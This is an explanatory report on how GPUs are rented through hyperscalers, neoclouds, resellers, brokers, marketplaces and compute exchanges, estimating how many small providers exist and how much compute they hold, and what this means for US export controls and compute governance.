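# GPU rental by small clouds, brokers and marketplaces, and what it means for compute governance

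## What GPU rental is and how governments try to reach it

GPU rental, which regulators call remote access, is the sale of time on AI chips over a network. GPUs, or graphics processing units, were originally designed to draw images, but most AI models are now trained and run on them or on similar accelerators. The chip stays in a rack in someone else's building, or occasionally in someone's home, and the customer logs in, loads software and data, and pays by the second, hour or month.

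Sellers range from Amazon to people with a spare gaming PC, and *Top 70+ Cloud GPU Providers* (Dogan, 2026) tracks 71 cloud companies and platforms that rent out GPUs. Governments care about rental because a rented chip can do the same computation as a bought one. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company that cannot buy them may still be able to rent them in a third country.

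### What the customer gets

Forms of GPU rental differ mainly in how much of the machine the customer controls. With bare metal, the customer gets a whole physical server without the provider's software running on it. Customers doing large training runs tend to prefer this. With a virtual machine, a program called a hypervisor divides the server into slices that each behave like a separate computer. Dogan describes this as the most common form and the default at the big clouds. A container is lighter than a virtual machine, and runs the customer's software in an isolated package on an operating system controlled by whoever runs the machine. Customers have the least control when they get no machine and instead submit a job to a queue, or a model to a "serverless" service. The provider's software then finds a free GPU, does the work and bills for the time used.

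The form of rental also affects what a provider can know. A provider that runs a job queue launches every job itself, while one that hands over a bare server can normally see little more than the server's power use and the volume of its network traffic.

Renting is the usual way to get access to these chips, even for major AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own at most a small share of the compute (computing power) behind their models. Cloud companies supply the rest.

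Smaller customers rent GPUs to save money and to avoid paying for idle chips. In *What Is a Neocloud?* (2026), Vast.ai puts the price of renting four machines with Nvidia's H100 chip from a large cloud in early 2024 at nearly $300,000 a month. It also estimates that the price of a GPU hour can halve within five years, and the owner, not the customer, bears that loss. Vast.ai sells the cheaper alternative, so its figures deserve some caution, but Dogan also reports that the largest clouds typically charge three to six times as much as specialist firms for the same GPU. Dogan finds serverless billing cheaper still for customers who would keep the chips busy less than 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

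### Who rents to whom

A hyperscaler is one of the largest cloud or internet companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. Amazon, for example, rents out GPUs along with storage, databases and other services. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute.

A neocloud is a newer company whose main business is renting out GPUs. The largest is CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity according to Epoch AI, less than any hyperscaler. A small provider is any firm that offers GPUs for rent, whether or not it owns them, and is smaller than the large neoclouds. One example is TensorDock, a specialist on Dogan's list.

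Some firms rent out chips that belong to others. A reseller acquires capacity from an owner and sells it under its own name. Resellers can be large. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft acquires some compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. A broker matches buyers with owners for a fee and may hold no capacity itself. The same firm can be either, depending on the deal. Fluidstack, which Dogan lists as an aggregator of GPUs from several data-centre operators, is a broker if it only arranges the deal and a reseller if the customer's contract is with Fluidstack.

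A marketplace is a platform where many independent hosts list machines and renters choose among them. Vast.ai, the best known, also calls itself a neocloud, but it owns no hardware, which makes a large difference for enforcement. The host is the person or firm that physically controls the machine. On Salad, another marketplace, the hosts are owners of gaming PCs who let the network use them during idle hours. The tenant is the customer whose software runs on the machine. Tenants range from a student renting one GPU to OpenAI, which rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

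One company can hold several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, is a hyperscaler, a reseller and a tenant of neoclouds. Many neoclouds also lease space in other companies' data centres, so the data centre's landlord, the owner of the chips and the firm that bills the tenant may be three different businesses, possibly in three countries.

### Why governments look to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. Big clusters are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The paper cites an estimate of about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023, few enough to visit. An inspector can count the chips and look up their speed in a specification. Whoever holds a chip can also stop other people from using it, most crudely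 by unplugging it, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm or a dataset once it is on the internet.

The chips also come from only a few firms. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Those shares date from 2020 to 2023, but the argument does not depend on the exact percentages. A government with influence over a handful of companies could learn who is building large AI systems, steer chips towards some projects and away from others, and punish rule-breakers by cutting off their supply.

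The argument is weaker lower down the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues counted cloud computing among the concentrated links because a few large providers dominate it. This describes the hyperscalers well, but it is a poor description of a marketplace of home PCs. They also advise governments to exclude small-scale compute, which would include home PCs, from compute governance altogether. They accept that compute controls are less effective against small deployments, especially of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are easy to obtain.

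"Compute governance" covers two aims. Denial means keeping powerful chips from rival states, in practice mainly China. Detection means noticing when anyone uses a lot of compute for something dangerous, whether a foreign laboratory, a domestic start-up or a criminal group. US officials invoke both. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) wrote that it had designed its chip controls against both state and non-state malicious actors.

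The controls are much better suited to denial than to detection, because denial depends on who the customer is, while detection requires knowing what the customer runs. A nationality test would pass a properly documented American company with a reckless project and fail a Chinese-owned web shop with a routine workload.

### Licences, Country Group D:5 and the headquarters test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. It keeps a list of sensitive goods and requires a licence to send them to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses. Each licence covers a specific transaction. The exporter describes the goods, the recipient and the purpose, and BIS approves the transaction, refuses it or attaches conditions. The licence requirement can apply to a chip's first export from the United States, to a later re-export from one foreign country to another, and to a transfer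 between two parties inside the same country.

A licence requirement allows exports that BIS approves, but the way BIS reviews applications can make it close to a ban. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export advanced AI chips to China with a presumption of denial. It now reviews applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

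BIS sorts destinations into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The chip rules name Macau separately but treat it the same way.

A rule based on geography alone would be easy to get round, because a company in Shenzhen can open a subsidiary in Singapore. The rules therefore include a headquarters test, under which an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company, anywhere in the world, that has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does. The requirement dates from 17 November 2023. BIS restated it on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters had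 begun to ask whether it still held. They had reason to ask, because in January 2025 BIS had folded the test into a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads the guidance as resolving that ambiguity.

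This framework doesn't suit rental well. Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent buys the chips and a Chinese tenant logs in from Shanghai. The buyer passes the headquarters test, but the tenant using the chips would fail it. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November 2026 to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls this way.

Any such rule depends on somebody knowing who the tenant is. In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the provider verifies who its customer is and who owns it. Banks have long used these checks to catch money laundering. A name and a working credit card are not enough for the headquarters test, because the provider has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent. KYC is also a condition of the licences for China that became possible in January 2026. The rule's text in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal,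 requires the company that receives the chips to screen its own users so that unauthorised parties cannot access the chips remotely. A KYC check can establish a tenant's identity but reveals very little about the tenant's workload, so it helps far more with denial than with detection.

### Measuring chips: total processing performance

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

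TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet speeds normally include that doubling already, so in practice the calculation is the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits.

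Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the top tier of BIS's controls on AI chips. So does a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 if it fits that performance into a small enough area of silicon.

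If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS counts only "dense" operations, but manufacturers often advertise speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. On these chips, the shortcut doubles the 8-bit figure. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity for the faster version of the chip, and half that without it, according to a footnote. The dense figure is therefore 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 line.

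| Hardware | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips per million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 63 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 63 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 28 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 360,000 | 2,880,000 | 25 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 360,000 | 4,320,000 | 17 |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so the two have the same TPP. Both are well below 21,000, the ceiling for case-by-case review given in Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The B200 figure comes from the hardware vendor Exxact's *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*, which lists 72,000 trillion operations for a board of eight, halved here to exclude the gain from sparsity.

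An NVL72 is a cabinet of 72 GPUs wired so closely that Nvidia (2026) describes it as acting like a single massive GPU. Nvidia advertises 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the GB200 version, or 10,000 trillion per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* gives a dense speed of 5,000 trillion per chip, so the advertised total includes sparsity. In the newer GB300, the 4-bit speed sets the TPP. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second per chip, which gives a TPP of 60,000 (15,000 × 4), compared with 40,000 at 8 bits. The TPP of a larger quantity is the sum of the chips' TPPs, according to the copy of the licensing regulation at CustomsMobile. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP therefore corresponds to about 758 H100s, or a little over four GB200 racks.

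TPP measures speed, whereas researchers measure the work of training a model in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations in the run. A thousand H100s used for one month deliver roughly the same total FLOP as a hundred used for ten months, but only the group of a thousand exceeds 12 million TPP.

Those thousand H100s might be held by one hyperscaler or by fifty small providers, and it is not obvious which a government should prefer. With fifty providers, more firms could check a tenant's ownership, notice something odd and cut off access. But a tenant refused by one provider could try the others, and a tenant who rents a little from each may never look large to any of them. Whether having more providers helps or hinders enforcement depends on what they know about their tenants, what the law requires of them and how much compute they actually hold, and the answer may differ for denial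 and detection.

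## How many small providers there are and how much compute they hold

Several hundred small firms around the world rent out GPUs. By the best available estimates, those outside China own at most about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, and probably much less. Both figures are rough, because the number of firms comes from companies that rate or advertise GPU clouds, and the compute share comes from estimates of chip sales rather than counts of installed chips.

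### Counting the firms

The research firm SemiAnalysis tracked 124 providers in October 2024 and 169 in March 2025. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), the firm's second full rating of GPU clouds, put the total at 209 in November 2025. The newest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), published in September 2026, tracked 323, an increase of more than 50% in less than eleven months.

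SemiAnalysis' list includes hyperscalers, marketplaces and government-backed "sovereign" projects as well as neoclouds, and customers can't necessarily rent from every firm on it. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, noted that many of the neoclouds they knew of were not yet ready for customers. In 2025 SemiAnalysis rated 84 of the 209 providers on its list. In 2026 it reviewed 77 of 323, and only 19 of those 77 earned a medal. The list may have grown partly because SemiAnalysis searched more thoroughly, but new firms are also arriving. Scott (2026), in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*, mentions former cryptocurrency miners and data-centre landlords among them. SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, said that other firms had failed but did not name them.

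*State of GPU Cloud* (2026), from viabandwidth, an online directory of GPU and network companies, gives a much larger count of 588 operators as of July 2026. It classes 375 as direct operators with their own infrastructure, 76 as resellers and 32 as marketplaces, and leaves 105 unclassified.

The split between owners and resellers is less reliable than it looks. Only 157 of the 375 direct operators run their own network. The report describes the other 431 firms in the directory, including the remaining 218 direct operators, as selling capacity that sits elsewhere, so those 218 appear both as owners of infrastructure and as sellers of someone else's. A company can own every GPU it rents out and still use its landlord's internet addresses, so whether it runs its own network is weak evidence about who owns the chips.

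A month before that report, *1,009 GPU cloud providers, when most public lists track 63* (Higashi, 2026) gave a far higher total for the same directory. The most likely explanation is that the test for inclusion changed, since 421 providers are unlikely to have closed in a month. In June, a firm qualified if its own website advertised GPU compute. The July figures are based on checks against network and infrastructure evidence. Even so, the directory has some odd entries, including an unverified profile of SemiAnalysis as a GPU operator and another, with hourly prices, of SemiAnalysis' ratings website.

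The directory also has a commercial interest in the market being large, because it sells sponsorship of its reports and paid placement in its listings. It labels the placements and says they do not affect the figures.

| Source | Date | Count | What gets a firm onto the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| getdeploying.com, as cited by Higashi | June 2026 | 63 | Mostly firms that publish standard prices |
| Dogan | 2026 | 71 | Cloud companies and platforms renting out GPUs |
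| SemiAnalysis | September 2026 | 323 | SemiAnalysis knows of it, whether or not it is open for business |
| viabandwidth | July 2026 | 588 | Network or infrastructure evidence |
| viabandwidth | June 2026 | 1,009 | The firm's own website advertises GPU compute |

The short lists omit firms that quote prices only on request, and the longest list probably includes too many firms. A reasonable estimate is 300 to 600 firms. Nearly all of them are small providers, since perhaps a dozen are hyperscalers or large neoclouds.

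### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

None of these counts measures how many chips a firm has. The main public source on chip ownership is Epoch AI, which estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Epoch AI first estimates the total number of AI chips sold, mainly from manufacturers' revenue and average chip prices. It then converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100. This gives roughly the same result as comparing TPP for most chips, but not for the newest. Each GPU in a GB300 rack counts as about 2.5 H100s on Epoch AI's scale and about 3.8 by TPP, which for this GPU is based on 4-bit speed.

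Dividing the chips among owners takes more judgement. Epoch AI relies on Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It uses analysts' estimates to split that half between companies, and checks the result for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending. It also corrects for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the market average by a factor of

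(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* at a half and *d* between 5 and 10 per cent, Epoch AI raises its chip counts for the hyperscalers by about 3 to 6 per cent. It bases its count for CoreWeave on the company's own figures for GPUs and electrical capacity, and its count for xAI on the capacity of xAI's data centres.

The "Other" category contains the remaining compute. Nobody measures it directly, so overestimating the hyperscalers' share makes "Other" too small, and vice versa. An error of three percentage points is small relative to the hyperscalers' 71 per cent, but it could equal half of everything the small providers own.

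"Other" includes neoclouds, companies that buy chips for their own use, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. It also includes many sovereign AI projects, which accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies own most of those projects, and many of the owners are neoclouds outside the United States, so subtracting the projects from "Other" would also remove some neoclouds.

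Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that supplies it, not to customers such as OpenAI. By the same logic, a reseller with no hardware increases the number of providers but not the total compute.

### A ceiling on the small providers' share

The remaining 29 per cent far overstates the small providers' share, because it includes several large owners. Subtracting the owners that have published estimates gives a tighter upper limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also estimates that Chinese companies hold just over 5 per cent.

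| Owners removed, one after another | Amount removed (million H100-equivalents) | What remains (million) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 | 5.8 | 29% |
| Chinese companies' official purchases | 1.0 | 4.8 | 24% |
| CoreWeave, including chips not yet installed | 0.85 | 3.9 | 20% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3.4 | 17% |
| Tesla | 0.12 | 3.3 | 16% |
| Chips smuggled into China | 0.3 to 1.6 | 1.7 to 3.0 | 8 to 15% |

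The last row reflects Epoch AI's assumption that none of the chips it assigns to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI were smuggled. The smuggled chips must then come from the remainder. Most appear to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, so some of the hardware that small providers nominally bought may be in China.

Even the 8 to 15 per cent figure overstates the small providers' share, because it still includes large neoclouds such as Nebius and Lambda, along with the enterprises, laboratories and sovereign projects. A single-digit share seems most likely, but the sources don't give a minimum. The hyperscalers' share, on which these estimates depend, is also uncertain. Epoch AI has elsewhere put it at about two-thirds, which would add roughly four percentage points to every remainder in the table.

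SemiAnalysis' figures suggest that the smallest firms hold very little compute. Patel and colleagues estimated that the 26 providers in their first rating made up about 90 per cent of the GPU rental market by volume. Eight months later, Nanos and colleagues rated 84 providers and estimated their share at 95 per cent. The 58 extra firms added only about five points, and the other 125 firms on the list shared the last 5 per cent. The rental market can't be bigger than the world's stock of chips, so those 125 firms held at most a million H100-equivalents between them, or 8,000 each on average. The true figure is probably far lower, because hyperscalers keep many of their chips for themselves.

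Small providers therefore have a larger share of the compute for rent than of all compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the main AI laboratories inside Google and Meta used about 2.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, none of which was available to outside customers. Advertising and search used more.

CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If "larger" refers to compute, those 15 firms together had less than about 850,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest of them, and every neocloud ranked below it in those regions, would each have had less than a fifteenth of that, or about 57,000. The estimate makes CoreWeave look good and may already be out of date. Scott reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $3.66 billion for CoreWeave and $974 million for Nebius's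 AI cloud, so Nebius's AI cloud alone now has more than a quarter of CoreWeave's revenue.

Even one per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than 260 times the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. But OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, over half of the maximum the table leaves for small providers and everyone else in the remainder combined.

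### How a market can gain sellers and become more concentrated

SemiAnalysis' list grew from 124 firms to 209 during roughly the same period that the hyperscalers' share rose. Both can happen at once because a firm with eight GPUs adds as much to a count of firms as Microsoft does.

Suppose five equally large firms and 50 small ones own 1,000 chips between them, and later the number of small firms grows to 150 and the total number of chips to 8,000. The large firms' shares in this example are Epoch AI's figures for the hyperscalers. The eightfold growth is roughly what seven quarters would bring at 3.3 times a year, the average rate since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The other numbers are invented.

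| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by the five large firms | 630 (63%) | 5,680 (71%) |
| Number of small firms | 50 | 150 |
| Chips owned by the small firms | 370 (37%) | 2,320 (29%) |
| Chips per small firm | 7.4 | 15.5 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 821 | 1,014 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration, is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share. Squaring gives small firms very little weight, so the 150 small firms contribute about 6 points of the total 1,014.

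In this example, the number of small firms triples, their average size doubles, and their combined stock of chips grows more than sixfold, but their share of the market falls by eight percentage points. A regulator that could reach only the five large firms would cover a larger share of the market than before, but would miss six times as many chips.

Much of the hyperscalers' lead comes from chips that small providers could not buy. Google's own processors, called TPUs, account for almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world's total, and Google owned essentially all of them until the end of 2025. Among Nvidia chips alone, the hyperscalers' share is closer to 60 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that owners it doesn't list separately hold roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute, and that most of that quarter may belong to neoclouds.

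### Consumer cards, idle chips and double counting

Epoch AI's totals cover data-centre chips, so they exclude the gaming cards that people rent out through marketplaces such as Salad. These cards are common in this market. Of the 588 operators in viabandwidth's directory, 158 list a gaming card, the RTX 4090, but the directory counts firms rather than cards, so the number of cards they offer is unknown.

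Ownership data is also a poor guide to how much compute a customer could rent today. Chips can take weeks or months after a sale to become part of a working cluster, and CoreWeave had an estimated 70,000 H100-equivalents waiting for power at the end of 2025. Installed chips may already be under contract. In September 2026 Nanos and colleagues wrote that GPU supply had "gone to zero", which suggests that few providers then had much to spare. Some marketplaces instead depend on the idle hours of home PCs, and the ownership data can't show how much compute they have free at any moment.

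viabandwidth found 339 operators offering H100s. Adding up what they advertise would overstate the supply by an unknown amount, because a chip's owner, a reseller and a marketplace can all offer the same chip. Epoch AI counts each chip once, under its owner.

The chips' location is also unclear. Epoch AI's ownership estimates don't divide them by country, and Higashi found that only 170 of 1,009 providers published a list of the countries they serve. In the July directory, 22 operators said they had capacity in Singapore, but the listing doesn't show whether they use separate facilities or sell capacity in the same few.

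## How capacity passes through resellers, brokers and marketplaces

A leaseholder, a broker and a platform may all stand between the owner of a chip and the tenant who uses it. Each learns part of what a regulator would want to know and passes on only what the next firm needs to do business.

### From the chip maker to the tenant

TSMC makes the GPUs that Nvidia designs, and a server assembler such as Dell or Supermicro builds eight of them into one machine. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts a typical opening quote for an H100 server at $270,000. The owner buys the servers and installs them in its own building, or in space it leases from a data-centre landlord that supplies the power and cooling.

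A GPU server is heavy and expensive and has to be shipped to a known address, but once it is installed, only access to it changes hands. The owner can sell access directly to tenants or lease the servers to a reseller, and either may use a broker to find customers. At the end of the chain, a platform gives the tenant a login, starts the machine and takes the payment.

Some firms divide these roles further. Nanos and colleagues write that Cirrascale helps customers buy their own servers, then houses the servers and arranges repairs. Lockwood notes that other GPU clouds run on control software from outside companies such as Rafay.

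Someone other than a server's owner may be able to turn it off. Each server contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that keeps working when the main system crashes. Anyone with its password can remotely restart the server, or wipe it and install a new operating system. Patel and Nishball describe a separate network for this remote management, which also carries readings of temperature and power draw. An owner that hands over the password can still unplug the server, but someone else has day-to-day control.

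### Subletting a wholesale lease

The largest leases run for four or five years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that AI laboratories dominate this part of the market, leasing clusters of 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts is enough for about 24,000 GPUs in GB300 racks.

In these deals, a hyperscaler often leases the capacity from a neocloud and resells it to the laboratory. The neocloud can then borrow cheaply, because a company with a top credit rating owes the rent, and the hyperscaler earns a margin without buying chips. The neocloud generally still knows who will use the cluster in deals this large, because the laboratories have a lot of influence over its design.

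Smaller sublets are harder to track. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis had heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces. This is hearsay, but renters did have an incentive, because the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Anyone who had locked in the lower price and had spare GPUs could sublet them at a profit. Companies also sublet to limit a loss. SF Compute, which now runs an exchange for GPU time, began as an AI laboratory that had rented too large a cluster and had to sublet it or go out of business.

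In a simple sublet, the leaseholder still owes the owner the full rent and still receives the owner's invoices. The owner can ban subletting in the lease or insist on approving each subtenant, but if the rent arrives on time, the owner has little commercial reason to ask who is using the machines.

### Brokers

Patel and Nishball compare brokers to estate agents. The client says which chips it wants, how many, where and for how long. The broker finds out which owners and leaseholders have capacity, negotiates terms and introduces the two sides. If the client then signs directly with the supplier, the broker has no further role after collecting its fee, and the client may never learn how large the fee was.

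Shadeform does this alongside an online marketplace. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *Shadeform* that the company owned no GPUs but gave access to those of 23 providers, the most they had seen on any marketplace. They also found that it named the provider behind each machine. Much of its revenue now comes from arranging large bare-metal clusters, particularly for clients in Taiwan, Japan and India. Nvidia has also launched its own aggregator, DGX Cloud Lepton.

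Brokers are most useful when capacity is scarce. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself, which gives it access to unpublished prices and a commercial interest in the market it reports on.

Prime Intellect does more than a broker. According to Sacra's *Prime Compute Meta-Cloud Marketplace*, it lists many providers' GPUs together, handles login and billing itself, and takes a margin on each rental. Handling login and billing gives it a record of the tenant throughout the rental, which is much more useful to an investigator than a broker's record of the deal at signing.

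### Marketplaces with independent hosts

On Vast.ai, a host installs the platform's software on a Linux machine, sets a price and chooses how long the offer stays open. Tenants search the listings by chip, price, location and reliability. When a tenant picks a machine, the platform starts the tenant's software in a container on that machine and collects the payment.

*The Supply Side*, Martin's guide to Vast.ai, describes hosts ranging from gamers with one to four GPUs to data centres with more than a thousand. Martin says a new host can be online within hours, without an application or interview, and estimates that Vast.ai keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the rent, but gives no sources for either claim.

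Vast.ai knows much more about some hosts than others. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, the company says it documents the ownership, identity and source of funds of the data centres in its "secure cloud". For an ordinary host, the label "verified" means Vast.ai has tested the machine for reliability.

Tenants learn even less. In *Vast.ai*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe renting a machine in Czechia and being unable to tell from the platform who ran it. A lookup of its internet address suggested two possible companies. They also found that tenants could pay by card or through two cryptocurrency services.

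The host doesn't need to know the tenant either. Under the terms of TensorDock, which also has independent hosts, the tenant and the host accept separate agreements with the platform. Yet a host may be able to see much of the workload, because the tenant's container runs on the host's operating system. Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* therefore advises tenants to encrypt sensitive data and keep passwords off rented machines. A gamer renting out a GPU might be able to inspect a tenant's training run, but wouldn't know the tenant's name and probably wouldn't know what to look for.

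The host can always disconnect the machine, but doing so during a rental breaks Vast.ai's rules. In *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?*, the company says that removing a listing only prevents new rentals and that hosts must keep the machine available until every existing contract ends.

Runpod still offers machines from independent hosts in its Community Cloud, but its *Community Cloud host program* no longer accepts new hosts, and existing ones must pass an identity check. Runpod charges $1.99 an hour for an H100 in the Community Cloud and $2.89 in its Secure Cloud, which uses professional data centres.

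Platforms like this have many customers who spend very little. Dogan cites card-payment data from the finance company Ramp for the first quarter of 2026. Runpod had 27.7 per cent of GPU-cloud buyers in that data but only 0.5 per cent of spending, while Crusoe, a large neocloud, had 3 per cent of buyers and 27.7 per cent of spending. Checking one Crusoe customer therefore covers, on average, several hundred times as much spending as checking one Runpod customer.

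Token-based networks such as Akash and io.net are marketplaces built around a cryptocurrency token. Lium, another of them, passes 95 per cent of the rent to hosts and also pays them in tokens for supported GPUs that sit idle, according to MiningBoard. Almost all of Lium's capacity is in data centres, so these networks are not necessarily made up of home PCs. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* puts Akash in its "underperforming" category. The main difference for enforcement is that the payment record leads to a crypto wallet, whose owner somebody still has to identify.

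### An exchange for blocks of GPU time

SF Compute sells GPU time through an order book, like a stock exchange. The unit of sale is one eight-GPU server for one hour. According to SF Compute's *Orders*, a buyer names a number of servers, a start and end time and a maximum price, and a seller names a minimum. If the orders are compatible, the trade goes through. Otherwise, the exchange cancels the buyer's order unless the buyer has asked to leave it open.

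Buyers can resell GPU time they don't need. Once a sale goes through, the exchange gives the seller at least five minutes' notice before shutting down anything they are running in the hours sold. SF Compute says customers get back 25 per cent of what they spend on average, which would cut the net price of a $4.50 GPU hour to about $3.38.

A buyer can also make a reservation "callable", which immediately puts the time back on sale at a higher price. Someone who offers up to $20 for a server-hour might set a resale price of $25. If another customer buys the hour, the first buyer receives $25 less a fee, and their software stops with at most a minute's warning. Callable time doesn't count towards SF Compute's limit on each customer's holdings.

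SF Compute's *Orderbook* publishes the machine type, number of servers, dates and price of each order, but not the identities of the buyer and seller. SF Compute itself has far more information about the trades, because customers contract with its own trading company, according to SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025).

SF Compute also controls the hardware, even though ownership and trading on its exchange are spread over many parties. Under its *Cluster Requirements*, suppliers must hand over bare servers, access to the management controllers and control of the network that links the GPUs. SF Compute can therefore restart or wipe a server without asking its owner, who may be an investor with no part in running it.

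SF Compute runs a service, givemeanode, that buys time on the exchange and supplies servers for its customers' work. If an outside firm resold time in the same way, SF Compute would know the firm but not necessarily the people using the servers.

Compute futures separate buyers from users. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. If the parties settle it in cash, one pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price, and neither receives any GPU time. A data-centre owner might use one to insure against falling rents, and BCG (2026) expects trading in compute to lower such owners' borrowing costs. SF Compute's trades end in delivery of machine time, known as physical settlement, but a trader can still buy time for next month and sell it next week. A regulator looking for users needs to know who holds the time when the servers start, and a list of everyone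 who has traded it would mostly be a distraction.

### Prices and bidding

Providers rent out the same machine on different terms. With on-demand rental, the tenant pays a fixed hourly price and keeps the machine as long as it likes. A reserved machine costs less because the tenant commits to a period and often pays in advance. An interruptible machine, which Amazon calls a spot instance, is usually cheapest, but the provider can take it back. Vast.ai's *Rental Types FAQ* advertises discounts of up to 50 per cent for reserved machines and 50 to 80 per cent for interruptible ones.

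Vast.ai allocates interruptible machines by continuous bidding. Suppose a host sets a minimum of $0.80 an hour. Tenant A bids $1.00 and gets the machine. Tenant B then bids $1.20, so the platform stops A's software and starts B's. Tenant C then rents the machine on demand for $2.00, which takes priority over any bid, so B's software stops too. When C leaves, B resumes, and A waits until B finishes or A raises its bid. Meanwhile, A's files stay on the disk, and A keeps paying for storage.

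Three tenants have now used one machine, perhaps in one afternoon. An investigator who knows only the machine and the date would need the platform's log, with exact times, to tell whose job it was running.

IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found published H100 prices ranging from $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces to $12.29 at hyperscalers. Ai Mining Co., which tracks listings on more than 30 marketplaces, also reports that prices for the same card differ widely and change daily. According to PulseAugur's *GPU rental prices show early signs of volatility and transparency*, Shane Snider wrote in the trade publication Data Center Knowledge that prices were becoming more transparent but also more fragmented and volatile.

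These are asking prices, and the cheapest machine may be unreliable or already taken. The prices can also be for different products. AIMultiple, which publishes Dogan's list, warns that its price index combines versions of a chip that have different connections and sometimes different amounts of memory. A hyperscaler's price includes services that a marketplace host doesn't offer.

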